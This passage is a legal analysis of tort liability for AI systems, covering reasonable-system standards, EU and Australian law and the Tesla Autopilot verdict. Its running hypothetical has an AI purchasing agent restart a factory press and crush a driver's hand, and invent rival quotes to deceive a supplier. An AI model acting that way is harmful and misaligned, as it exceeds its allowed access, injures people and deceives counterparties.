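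N is also hard to estimate. Weil would have evaluators work out, for each route to catastrophe, how likely the system is to be able to take it and, if able, how likely it would be to do so. If they can't tell a risk of 0.2% from one of 0.02%, the bill in the clinical trial could be $2 billion or $200 million. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate and have to make it earlier, before any system has failed.

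American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they have been wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. A legislature could remove the requirement of recklessness, but not the limit on multiples, which comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. It could also be unfair to make a developer that was neither reckless nor careless pay $2 billion for a catastrophe that never happened.

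Compulsory insurance, which Weil also proposes, looks more practical. Developers would need more cover as their models became more dangerous, and a developer that could neither buy insurance nor show it had enough money of its own couldn't deploy its system. The premium would make a developer take account of the risk from the day it released the model, before anyone was hurt. Insurers would still have to estimate that risk, but they would lose their own money if they got it badly wrong.

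### One rule for every AI system

In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) opposes a blanket rule of strict liability for three reasons. First, AI systems differ too much for a single rule, since an AI-enabled treadmill doesn't pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Second, negligence and product liability have a long record of adapting to new technologies. Special legislation can address potential catastrophes, and insurance can cover most losses that tort law leaves uncompensated. Third, no current theory of tort law could justify a separate system for harms by AI.

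The first reason is decisive against a rule for all AI, but it hardly affects Weil's proposal, which is about the most advanced systems. The second reason depends on whether special legislation or insurance fills the gaps. Without either, the delivery driver whose hand was crushed still has no claim.

*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, offers the kind of theory that Henderson thinks is missing. According to this theory, people owe one another care that involves perceiving a situation and responding as a human would. Anyone who hands that task to a machine no longer provides such care, and should compensate the people the machine injures even if using it was reasonable. This explains why machines might be different, but it also means that a company that replaces its human staff with a machine that injures half as many people may owe more compensation than before,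 because it now pays for injuries that are nobody's fault. Under the theory, the company owes that extra compensation because it chose to delegate. Someone who cares mainly about preventing injuries would worry that this discourages companies from using the safer machine.

### What legislatures have chosen

The European Union has moved furthest from fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software and AI systems. In England, by contrast, standalone software probably isn't a product, though an AI-enabled fridge is. As Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains, a claimant under the directive must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the producer acted unreasonably. A product is defective if it lacks the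 safety that people are entitled to expect. This test is less like negligence than California's comparison of risks and benefits, although a court may still consider whether a safer design was available.

The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the producer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The producer can rebut all these presumptions. They would help the delivery driver but not the hinge supplier, because the directive compensates only individuals, for injury and for damage to private property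 or data, and doesn't cover a business's lost profits.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. Under it, courts would have presumed that a defendant's proven carelessness had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product directive therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

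California made a much narrower change. Under AB 316, passed in 2025, defendants can't avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, as Ramakrishnan notes. The people behind the agent therefore couldn't be excused just because it decided to restart the press. But the statute doesn't create strict liability. The driver must still prove negligence or a defect, and the developer may still argue that the injury was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

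In November 2026 Australia chose a duty of care that individuals can enforce. Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026) reports that the new law requires online services, including AI chatbots, to protect users from seriously harmful material and to make sure their own features don't cause harm. People can sue a provider whose breach of that duty substantially contributed to their loss. Courts can award damages for emotional distress, which American negligence law seldom allows. The maximum fine is 5% of a provider's worldwide revenue or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater. The duty and the right to sue take effect 12 months after the law receives Royal Assent.

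The Australian law still depends on fault, and according to its explanatory memorandum, a single harmful interaction doesn't by itself prove a breach. Suppose a chatbot urges a teenager to self-harm in one conversation, and the teenager does. In Europe the family could argue that this was an obvious malfunction, and the provider would then have to disprove the defect. In Australia the family would need both the transcript and evidence about the provider's safeguards.

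## Should an AI system have its own standard of reasonableness?

The delivery driver whose hand was crushed in the metal press can't prove that anyone at the furniture maker or the developer was careless. But the driver could argue that the purchasing agent, which restarted the press, itself performed badly. Under a reasonable-system standard, a court would compare the agent with humans, other AI systems or both, and a company would pay if its system fell short.

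Some lawyers would apply negligence only to people. An analysis in Lawfare takes this approach and would hold users at fault for using a system carelessly, even if someone else trained it. According to HSF Kramer, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft expected English courts to examine the AI system itself as well as whether people had taken reasonable steps.

### Judging the machine's act

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) compares three accidents on a building site. In the first, a crane operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. In the second, the crane tips over in normal use. In the third, a computer is operating the crane and drops the frame in the wrong place. Abbott thinks American law treats the third accident like the second, as a product defect, although it has more in common with the first because the computer was doing the operator's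 job and made the same kind of mistake.

Abbott would judge the third accident in two steps. First, the supplier remains strictly liable unless it proves that the computer is probably safer, on average, than a person. If it proves this, the court ignores how engineers designed the computer and asks whether its act was careless. At first, the court would judge that by what a reasonable crane operator would have done. The supplier can later become strictly liable again, for example if a carmaker predicted one death every 200 million miles and its cars actually kill someone every 50 million.

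Abbott's aim is to get safer machines into use sooner. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If a person and a computer each drive ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total only to 101, but replacing the person with a second copy of the original computer reduces it to 20. Abbott concludes that weakening the incentive to improve machines can be worthwhile if more people then switch to them.

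The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that strict liability prevents the switch. Abbott cites an estimate that 94% of crashes involve human error. If even half of those errors led to liability, human drivers and their insurers would pay for 47 of the 100 deaths the drivers caused, while the computer's maker would pay for all 10 deaths the computer caused. Strict liability is a serious obstacle mainly when a machine is only slightly safer than the people it replaces, or when buyers don't notice what they save on insurance.

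### A benchmark that moves

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would decide the whole question by injury rate. People alone would set too low a bar, because AI can and should outperform them at many tasks. Other AI systems alone often can't set one, because there are too few of them. Diamantis therefore combines the two groups. A system is negligent if it causes injuries more often than all the people and AI systems engaged in the same type of conduct, taken together. For driving, the benchmark is

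(injuries caused by people + injuries caused by AI) / (miles driven by people + miles driven by AI)

Suppose people cause 4 injuries per million miles and AI systems cause 1.

| Who drives | Miles driven by people | Miles driven by AI | Total injuries | Benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people | 900 million | 100 million | 3,600 + 100 = 3,700 | 3.7 |
| Half and half | 500 million | 500 million | 2,000 + 500 = 2,500 | 2.5 |

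A system that causes 3 injuries per million miles meets the standard when people do most of the driving, but fails it once AI systems drive half the miles, even if its own performance hasn't changed. Diamantis regards this as an advantage, because the standard for AI rises as algorithms improve and spread. This seems fair to a company still selling the old system, but it is harder on one that sold its cars years ago and can't replace their sensors.

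Diamantis also says that the standard would encourage firms to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall. Whether it would depends on whose driving a new system replaces. If people cause four injuries per million miles, AI systems cause one, and each group drives half the miles, the benchmark is 2.5. A new system that causes three injuries per million miles would prevent one for every million miles it takes over from people, but add two for every million it takes over from other AI systems. The benchmark correctly discourages its release if it takes over equal mileage from each. In a rural district where no other self-driving car operates, however, the benchmark would discourage a firm from releasing the system even though it would prevent injuries.

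The benchmark also makes liability all-or-nothing. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles when the benchmark is 3.7 injuries per million miles. At a rate of 3.6 it injures 36 people and its owner pays none of them, but at 3.8 it injures 38 and the owner pays them all. The owner has a very strong reason to get below the benchmark and, until the benchmark changes, little reason to go further. Ordinary negligence has a similar threshold, since a defendant who takes just enough care pays nothing. But a court applying the Hand formula can still ask whether another precaution was worth its cost. If a $100,000 repair would have prevented five of the 36 injuries, leaving it out was probably careless, even though the fleet was safer than average.

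### Choosing whom to compare

How broadly a court reads "the same type of conduct" can decide the case. Suppose people drive 600 million of their 900 million miles on motorways, where they cause 2 injuries per million miles, and the other 300 million in cities, where they cause 8. Their overall rate is still 4. A self-driving lorry that uses only motorways and causes 3 injuries per million miles would pass the overall benchmark of 3.7, though it is 50% more dangerous than people on the same roads. A robotaxi that causes 5 injuries per million miles in city traffic would fail, though it is much safer than human drivers there.

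A court should compare a self-driving lorry with motorway drivers and a robotaxi with city drivers. But a company will prefer whichever comparison makes its system look good, and lawyers can narrow the comparison further by weather, time of day or type of vehicle.

The human group raises a different problem. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that the reasonable person is not the average person. The average person sometimes texts while driving, and the reasonable person doesn't. Suppose drunk, drowsy and texting drivers cover 10% of the human miles and cause 1,350 of the 3,600 injuries. The other drivers cause 2,250 injuries over 810 million miles, or about 2.8 per million. The system that causes 3 beats the combined average but is slightly worse than people who drive properly. (British legislation on automated vehicles uses a "careful and competent" driver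 as its benchmark instead.)

If a new system would replace drunk drivers as often as sober ones, the average for all drivers is the right figure for deciding whether it would reduce injuries. But that average is a poor measure of reasonable care, because it lets a company excuse its system by pointing to other people's negligence.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Suppose a self-driving car mistakes a low moon for a traffic light and brakes hard on an open motorway. The car behind hits it and a passenger breaks her neck. The system causes 3 injuries per million miles, below the benchmark of 3.7.

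Under Diamantis's standard the passenger gets nothing. Under Abbott's test the passenger would probably win, because no reasonable driver stops for the moon. In a June 2024 interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Corporate Crime Reporter asked Diamantis about a harder case, in which a self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone. He confirmed that the firm would not be liable if its system caused fewer accidents than the baseline.

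Rane would consider the type of mistake as well as the number, asking whether a person could understand the mistake, work around it and limit the damage. For example, drivers leave a gap because they expect the car ahead to brake for certain reasons, and they can't prepare for reasons that would never occur to them. That danger is real, but the injury rate already includes the crashes it causes, so counting them again because the mistake was strange needs a further justification. A better justification is that a strange mistake suggests the system may fail in conditions its tests didn't cover, which makes its measured injury rate a less reliable guide to future injuries.

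Rane proposes the reasonable person standard mainly as a goal for researchers who build and test models, and as a minimum where the stakes are high, such as in policing. A record of erratic behaviour would not excuse a model, just as limited intelligence did not excuse Menlove over his haystack. Rane allows an exception for systems that are useful because they don't think like people, such as programs that play Go or predict protein shapes, as long as they stay within those tasks. What counts as reasonable also varies from place to place. A model built in the United States to spot poachers from the air might flag an African farmer shooting a predator to protect livestock.

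Abbott's test has the odd consequence that the supplier of a safer machine can expect to lose a larger share of its cases than the supplier of a machine that errs as people do. Once a computer stops making human mistakes, most of the mistakes it still makes will be ones people don't make, and its supplier will lose nearly every case. That is close to the strict liability Abbott wanted to relax, though it may not matter much if the computer causes very few accidents.

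### Harm to one group

Abbott considers a self-driving car that has fewer collisions overall but more with white cars. The supplier would still get the benefit of the negligence test, even in a case about a collision with a white car, because fewer collisions in total are better, provided those with white cars don't do disproportionate harm.

White cars are an easy example because their owners can buy another colour. Suppose instead that human drivers cause 4 injuries per million miles, 0.1 of them to wheelchair users, while the system causes 3, 0.3 of them to wheelchair users. The system is safer for almost everyone but three times as dangerous for wheelchair users. Under Diamantis's overall benchmark, an injured wheelchair user has no claim. Under Abbott's test, the supplier passes the first step, but the wheelchair user can still win by showing that a careful driver would have stopped.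 Abbott reaches a similar result for software that reads scans better than doctors overall but is worse at finding lung cancer. If a doctor should have detected the cancer, the software's supplier would probably be liable.

A court could fix the rate test by calculating a separate benchmark for wheelchair users. It can't do this for every group, because small groups suffer few injuries, and a rate based on so few is hard to prove. Judging the act that caused the injury avoids this problem because it requires evidence of only one accident.

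### Advice and bargaining

Regulators count vehicles' miles and crashes, but nobody keeps similar records for advice. In *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence*, Flenley takes up Philip Morgan's question of which standard of care should apply to legal work done by an AI agent. A test based on error rates would first require a unit of legal work, and different units can give opposite answers.

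Suppose a lawyer gives harmful advice to one client in 1,000, and each client asks 20 questions. A chatbot gives one harmful answer in 10,000, and each user asks five questions. The chatbot is safer per person, since it harms one user in 2,000, but twice as dangerous per answer, since the lawyer gives one harmful answer in 20,000. Neither measure is obviously wrong. Many of the chatbot's users would never have paid for a lawyer, so the relevant comparison for them may be with no advice at all. Injuries are also difficult to count, because clients often don't find out that advice was bad.

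Diamantis told Corporate Crime Reporter that AI already causes harms such as anti-competitive pricing, discriminatory hiring and privacy violations. Examples involving driving are much easier to work with, partly because state governments already collect the data. When an AI gives a wrong answer about the law, it makes more sense to ask whether a competent lawyer could have given it. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose diverse approaches to AI liability rather than a single rule, and advice seems to need a different approach from driving.

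A rate is an even worse test for deliberate wrongs. Suppose the purchasing agent invents a rival quote in 5% of negotiations and human buyers do so in 10%. A human buyer who lied to the hinge supplier couldn't defend a fraud claim by showing that most buyers lie more often. If the law treats the agent's false quote as intentional, its owner shouldn't have that defence either.

The case of the crushed hand is easier to judge under either method. A human buyer who entered a factory's control system and restarted a press without checking that everyone was clear would be careless. The agent would probably also fail a test based on injury rates, because human buyers almost never injure anyone by restarting machinery. But that result depends on classifying the activity as buying rather than operating presses, where some injuries are normal.

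### One act or a million decisions

Negligence law ordinarily judges what the defendant did on a particular occasion. A surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient can't defeat the claim by pointing to a thousand successful operations, and a bad record wouldn't prove that the surgeon was careless this time. Selbst discusses this conflict between statistical facts and individual responsibility. If a court judges an AI system by its injury rate, it judges how the system generally behaves, and the injured person may never learn whether anything went wrong in their own case.

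The reply is that software, unlike a surgeon, applies the same policy on every occasion. Ten thousand cars may run the same model, so a developer that changes how one responds to a shadow on the road changes how all of them respond. The decision that injured the victim is one application of a policy that the developer chose to release, or at least accepted.

Suppose a developer has to decide how readily its cars should brake when they detect something they can't identify. With a cautious setting, the fleet injures 20 people a year in rear-end collisions and 5 pedestrians, compared with 8 and 30 with a less cautious one. The cautious setting therefore prevents 13 injuries a year. Now suppose a car with that setting brakes for a paper bag and the driver behind is hurt. A careful human would have driven over the bag, so the car's act looks unreasonable on its own. But if the developer changed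 the setting to avoid such accidents, its cars would injure more people, most of them pedestrians.

This reply works for the braking setting because the developer can't reduce one kind of accident without increasing the other. It doesn't work for a fault that the developer could have repaired separately. If the car mistakes the moon for a traffic light and a cheap software change would fix that without affecting anything else, the fleet's good record is no more relevant than the surgeon's. A court should therefore apply the Hand formula to a policy, by asking what would have happened across the fleet if the developer had prevented this type of error. The overall injury rate can't show this, though it is useful evidence about whether the developer should have released the system at all.

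Even when the policy was reasonable, the driver behind is still injured and uncompensated, while the people who benefited were mostly pedestrians who will never know it. That is an argument for strict liability or insurance, but it doesn't show that the developer was careless.

### The economics of safety research

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) argue in *Liability for robots II* that negligence "cannot be meaningfully applied to robots", because a robot executes an algorithm and doesn't take care, and the chance of an error depends on how much its manufacturer spent on research. This is less damaging to Abbott than it sounds, because courts already compare outward conduct with a benchmark that some defendants can't meet, and a manufacturer can respond to liability even though its robot can't. But Guerra and colleagues also make the practical objection that courts don't know how much safety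 research is worth doing.

In their model, the expected harm is

(w × z × p × L) / r

Here w is how much the operator uses the robot, and z is how much the potential victim does whatever exposes them to it. The chance of an accident, p, depends on how careful both are. L is the size of the loss, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. That spending is a "durable precaution", meaning that once engineers develop a safer algorithm, every later use benefits from it. The manufacturer should keep spending until another dollar of research prevents only a dollar of harm.

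Suppose the top line of the formula comes to 400, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Research | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |

The best choice is $20 million. If a court mistakenly thought $10 million was reasonable, a manufacturer liable only for negligence would choose $10 million. A manufacturer that had to pay for the harm whether or not it was negligent would choose $20 million without a court having to work out the figure.

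Guerra and colleagues therefore propose "manufacturer residual liability". If only the operator or only the victim was careless, that party bears the loss. If both were careless, one of them bears it or they share it, depending on which version of negligence law applies. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays. The delivery driver would recover from the purchasing agent's developer, with no need to compare the agent with anything. Parisi stresses in *Liability or no liability?* that the manufacturer pays even if the robot had no defect and didn't malfunction.

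The result depends on operators and victims being careful, which they are in the model because carelessness would cost them more. Real operators skip maintenance and ignore warnings, and then the manufacturer pays nothing. If half the expected harm happened in such cases, the manufacturer in the example would spend about $14 million on research instead of $20 million, and the total cost would rise to about $42 million. The manufacturer would also have a reason to fit its robots with recorders that can prove the operator's carelessness. Good records would help courts, but the manufacturer would decide what the recorders capture.

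Operators who never expect to pay damages may also use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could charge operators by the mile or by the operation, so that heavy users pay for the risk they create. Manufacturers could not charge pedestrians this way, because they have no contract with them. Guerra and colleagues compare their rule with a proposal by the economist Steven Shavell, under which manufacturers of automated vehicles would be strictly liable but would pay damages to the state. Paying victims instead compensates them and gives them a reason to sue.

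The model excludes robots that operate without human control. The furniture maker can still override or maintain its purchasing agent, so the rule could apply to it. A driverless taxi with no human operator lacks one of the model's three parties, so the model's balance between the other two resolves little. Guerra, Parisi and colleagues (2024) bring this work together in *Robotic Torts* and again recommend residual liability.

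### Who pays when the system fails

A computer has no money, so if it is found to have acted unreasonably, somebody else has to pay. Abbott would hold the manufacturer and the rest of the supply chain liable under existing product liability rules, and those companies could reallocate the cost by contract. If a car's software fails to detect a truck while the human driver is watching a film, the manufacturer and the driver could both be liable. Abbott considers making the owner pay instead, as an employer pays for harm caused by an employee, but prefers the manufacturer because it can improve the product and because owners are often the victims.

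In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis would treat an algorithm as the employee of the corporation that has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The furniture maker benefits from the purchasing agent by keeping the discount, but control is divided. The developer can retrain the model, while the furniture maker gives the agent its instructions and decides which systems it can reach. The furniture maker therefore probably has enough control to count as the employer, but it can do little about an injury rate that comes from the model itself. If the agent fails a test of its general performance, the developer is the more sensible defendant, or at least should reimburse the furniture maker.

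Aviation shows that the operator may be held liable even when the automation is very capable. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, report that American courts have long held airlines, rather than manufacturers, liable for accidents caused by autopilots. Manufacturers wrote effective disclaimers and fought claims hard. Today they also benefit from detailed federal regulation and from the pilots' duty to watch the autopilot and take over if necessary, although that duty doesn't exist when there is no pilot.

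### What the standard would add to design-defect law

Abbott presents negligence as a more lenient rule for suppliers, but that is doubtful in states like California, whose test for a dangerous design already resembles negligence. Judging the computer's act could make some claims easier to prove. The passer-by under the unmanned crane would need to show only that a competent operator would have put the frame somewhere else, not how engineers should have written the software.

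That could save a lot of money. Peck expects courts to replace the requirement of a reasonable alternative design with standards based on what consumers reasonably expect, because it makes no sense to ask a claimant to examine and improve millions of lines of code. Rane likewise thinks that consumers' expectations take account of the nature of an error, while accuracy figures don't. But a consumer-expectations test may not help bystanders, as the fertiliser case showed. Comparing the system with a careful driver protects pedestrians more directly.

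Judging the act could also cover accidents that design-defect law misses. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has no data showing that one stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers use a certain street for drag racing. They say that lacking such local information wouldn't count as a design flaw. Comparing the car with a human visitor would excuse it, because the visitor wouldn't know these facts either. But if other cars in the same fleet had already skidded there a dozen times, a local driver who had seen it happen would be a better comparison.

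Diamantis's benchmark would expand liability in some cases and remove it in others. A company whose system performed worse than the benchmark would be liable even if nobody could have designed a better one, which would make it easier for victims to prove their case. But a company whose system met the benchmark would not be liable, even if it had left out an obvious and inexpensive improvement and the design would be defective under present law as a result. Victims would lose a claim they already have, and it is hard to see why a system's good average performance should take it away.

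Parts of a machine that don't replace human judgment don't need a new standard. If a self-driving taxi's engine explodes, the ordinary law of defective products applies, because the engine does nothing that a careful driver could have done instead.

### Holding people to the machine's standard

Abbott would eventually compare human drivers with computers too. Suppose a driver is doing 40 miles an hour when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead. A reasonable human driver couldn't stop in time, so today the driver might not be liable. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, Abbott would make the driver liable. The claimant would have to show that a computer could have done the driving and that using one was practicable, so a driver wouldn't be liable if such cars were unavailable or far too expensive. Computers would face the same rising standard. In a case about a self-driving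 Audi, a court could consider how quickly a self-driving Volvo stops, though Abbott doesn't settle whether the benchmark should be the customary, the average or the safest technology.

Abbott accepts that this would make people almost strictly liable for accidents, and compares them to below-average drivers, whom negligence law already holds to an ordinary standard. The comparison is imperfect because Menlove could have taken down his haystack, and a driver with slow reflexes can slow down. A driver who can't match a computer's reactions can often avoid liability only by letting the computer drive.

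That suggests judging the decision to drive rather than use an automated car, which would fit existing law better. Abbott objects that this test could punish people for doing the safer thing. Suppose automated cars are generally ten times safer than human drivers but only half as safe as them on ice, and a human driver skids on black ice that no reasonable person would have seen. If the court asks whether she should have used an automated car, it may find her negligent, because such cars are usually safer. If it asks what the computer would have done on that ice, she probably isn't liable. The objection is good when conditions change during a journey, but weaker when the driver could have checked the forecast and chosen accordingly.

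In medicine, the user's ability to check the AI's output matters too. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that better statistical performance alone doesn't create a duty in English law to use AI or follow its output. On its account, users need accessible information about a system before they adopt it, and they have a duty to follow a particular output only if they can see how the system reached it. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, develops the same two stages into a framework for when clinicians may, must or must not rely on AI. Requiring an explanation protects a doctor who sensibly distrusts an unexplained answer. But a patient harmed by a missed tumour could have no claim, even though the tool had found it, because the doctor couldn't see how the tool reached its answer.

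## How has the law judged automated driving?

Courts and prosecutors have dealt with several deaths involving cars that steer and brake by themselves, but in most of those cases a person was supposed to be supervising. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes Tesla's Autopilot as "Level 2", meaning the system helps steer and control speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. A robotaxi like those run by the American company Waymo drives itself within set limits, and nobody on board has to watch the road.

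At Level 2 there is always a human driver to blame, so the dispute is usually about whether the manufacturer should share the blame. When nobody is driving, the victim has to seek compensation from a company, and a court may have to decide how well the car should have driven.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. Its cruise control was limited to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured.

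The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but never used its emergency brakes or sounded an alarm. Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a visual alert. Tesla and the victims disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

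McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking. He knew that Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla had a record of his earlier inattention. The car sounded warnings when he ignored the road, and if he ignored those too, a "strikeout" disabled Autopilot. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on that drive. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive, and he often did.

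### The case against Tesla

Benavides's estate and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed two claims to go to trial, for defective design and failure to warn. She dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. Bystanders can sue over a dangerous product much more easily than over advertising that may have misled somebody else.

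The victims argued that the design lacked three safeguards.

| Missing safeguard | How it might have helped | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which stops Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads | McGee would have had to steer, and might not have reached for the phone | He could still have sped and been distracted |
| A camera that checks where the driver is looking | The car could have reacted when he looked down | Tesla's method, sensing hands on the wheel, met industry standards |
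| Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane | The car might have braked for the Tahoe | Tesla said no car in 2019 could have avoided the crash at that speed |

The argument that the emergency brakes should have come on looks the weakest. One of the victims' own experts had not firmly reached that conclusion. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, also argues that a car that brakes for things outside its lane will brake for threats that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it.

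Geofencing is easier to defend as a design. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it let drivers turn it on along two-lane county roads like this one. An expert for the victims reported that Tesla had the technology to prevent that. It is less clear that geofencing would have saved Benavides. The victims' experts agreed that it wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Still, if McGee had needed to keep the car in its lane himself, he would have had a strong reason not to feel around on the floor at 62 miles an hour.

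Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the claim about warnings survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen. McGee already knew he had to watch the road, but a prominent warning that the car might not stop for a parked vehicle could have corrected his belief that it would.

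On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Journal described the verdict as the first from a federal jury about a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

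### What the punitive damages required Tesla to have known

The jury could find the design defective without deciding what anyone at Tesla had been thinking. But the judge told the jurors that they could award punitive damages only if they found clear and convincing evidence of either intentional misconduct or gross negligence, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025).

Intentional misconduct meant that Tesla actually knew its conduct was wrong and highly likely to injure the victims, and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence meant conduct so reckless or careless that it showed conscious disregard for, or indifference to, the safety of the people exposed to it. Florida's courts describe the standard for carmakers as "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter".

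Under these definitions, general knowledge of a serious risk can be enough for gross negligence, which concerns everyone exposed to the danger. Intentional misconduct is hard to establish without knowledge that the particular victims would probably be hurt. Tesla could have been almost certain that some inattentive driver would crash while using Autopilot without knowing that Benavides and Angulo would probably be hurt, just as the manager in the hinge case could be almost certain that the agent would lie to some supplier. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla on appeal, points out that the jury made no specific findings about the company's culpability, so the verdict doesn't show that the jurors thought Tesla had intended any harm.

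Most of the evidence of what Tesla knew came from events well before the crash. After an earlier accident, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order changes, had recommended that Tesla limit its system to the conditions it was designed for. Bloom thought a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had been warned and was able to geofence Autopilot, but refused so it could develop its product and make more money.

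The victims also relied on Tesla's marketing, including a commercial that said "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee saw it, so it does little to show why he looked away. It is better evidence of Tesla's attitude to a risk it had been told about. Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a law firm writing from the defence side, thinks the size of the award shows how strongly such evidence can affect jurors.

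Tesla answered that its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on the wrong roads, and that it had introduced the strikeouts in 2016 for that reason. This is evidence of care, but also that Tesla knew about the danger. The jury then had to decide whether a lockout that a driver could undo in seconds was a serious attempt to deal with it. Reasonable people could disagree about that, which is a reason for caution when the standard is close to manslaughter and the proof has to be clear and convincing.

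### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending there.

In its motion to Bloom, Tesla (2025) had argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road. It also argued that the car met every industry standard and was as advanced as any on sale. Tesla warned that manufacturers will stop offering safety features if juries can punish them because a reckless driver misused one.

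Brett Schreiber, the victims' lead lawyer, replies that the verdict reflects shared responsibility. CBT News quotes him as calling the verdict an indictment of "Tesla's reckless and unsafe deployment of its system" rather than of autonomous vehicles in general.

Tesla's causation argument relies heavily on McGee's recklessness, but a driver's inattention is hardly unforeseeable to a company whose car had recorded it 23 times. Tesla argues more persuasively that the drivers in the earlier accidents had become complacent, while McGee was actively overriding the car with the accelerator. If the appeals court accepts that distinction, those accidents are weaker evidence that Tesla knew about the danger that killed Benavides.

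The argument about innovation is partly right. A company that sold a car without driver assistance would not have been sued over a missing geofence. But the victims objected to the lack of limits on where and how drivers could use Autopilot, not to Autopilot itself, and a carmaker can respond to the verdict by adding those limits.

Compliance with industry standards matters most to the punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner*, decided in February 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The court described the system as "state-of-the-art" and found no evidence that Tesla knew it was likely to cause death or serious injury. Tesla says a federal court applying Florida law has to follow that decision. Bloom distinguished it because the *Banner* court had ruled at an earlier stage with less evidence. Her case included evidence of Tesla's knowledge, other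 manufacturers' ability to avoid the danger and Tesla's own ability to fix the problem. Tesla says much of this evidence was discredited at trial, so the appeals court reviewing her case may have to look closely at what the jurors heard.

Even if Tesla loses on liability, it could pay much less. Florida usually limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, and Tesla argues that the limit should be three times its 33% share of the compensatory damages. It also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of that share.

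| Outcome | Punitive damages | Total for Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |

The victims would count the whole $129 million, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million*. The limit would then be three times that, or $387 million, which is well above the award. Tesla replies that a company only 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss could then face $900,000 in punitive damages on top of its $3,000 share. That would be a strange result, but a company with a small share of the fault may still have behaved badly if someone else behaved even worse.

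Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also filed a brief asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the lower limit. It adds that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist. Tesla had complained in its motion that arguments about missing data prejudiced the jury. The missing data is a reason for courts to be careful when a manufacturer controls the only record of what its car detected, though it doesn't make the car's design any worse.

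### Cases that Tesla settled

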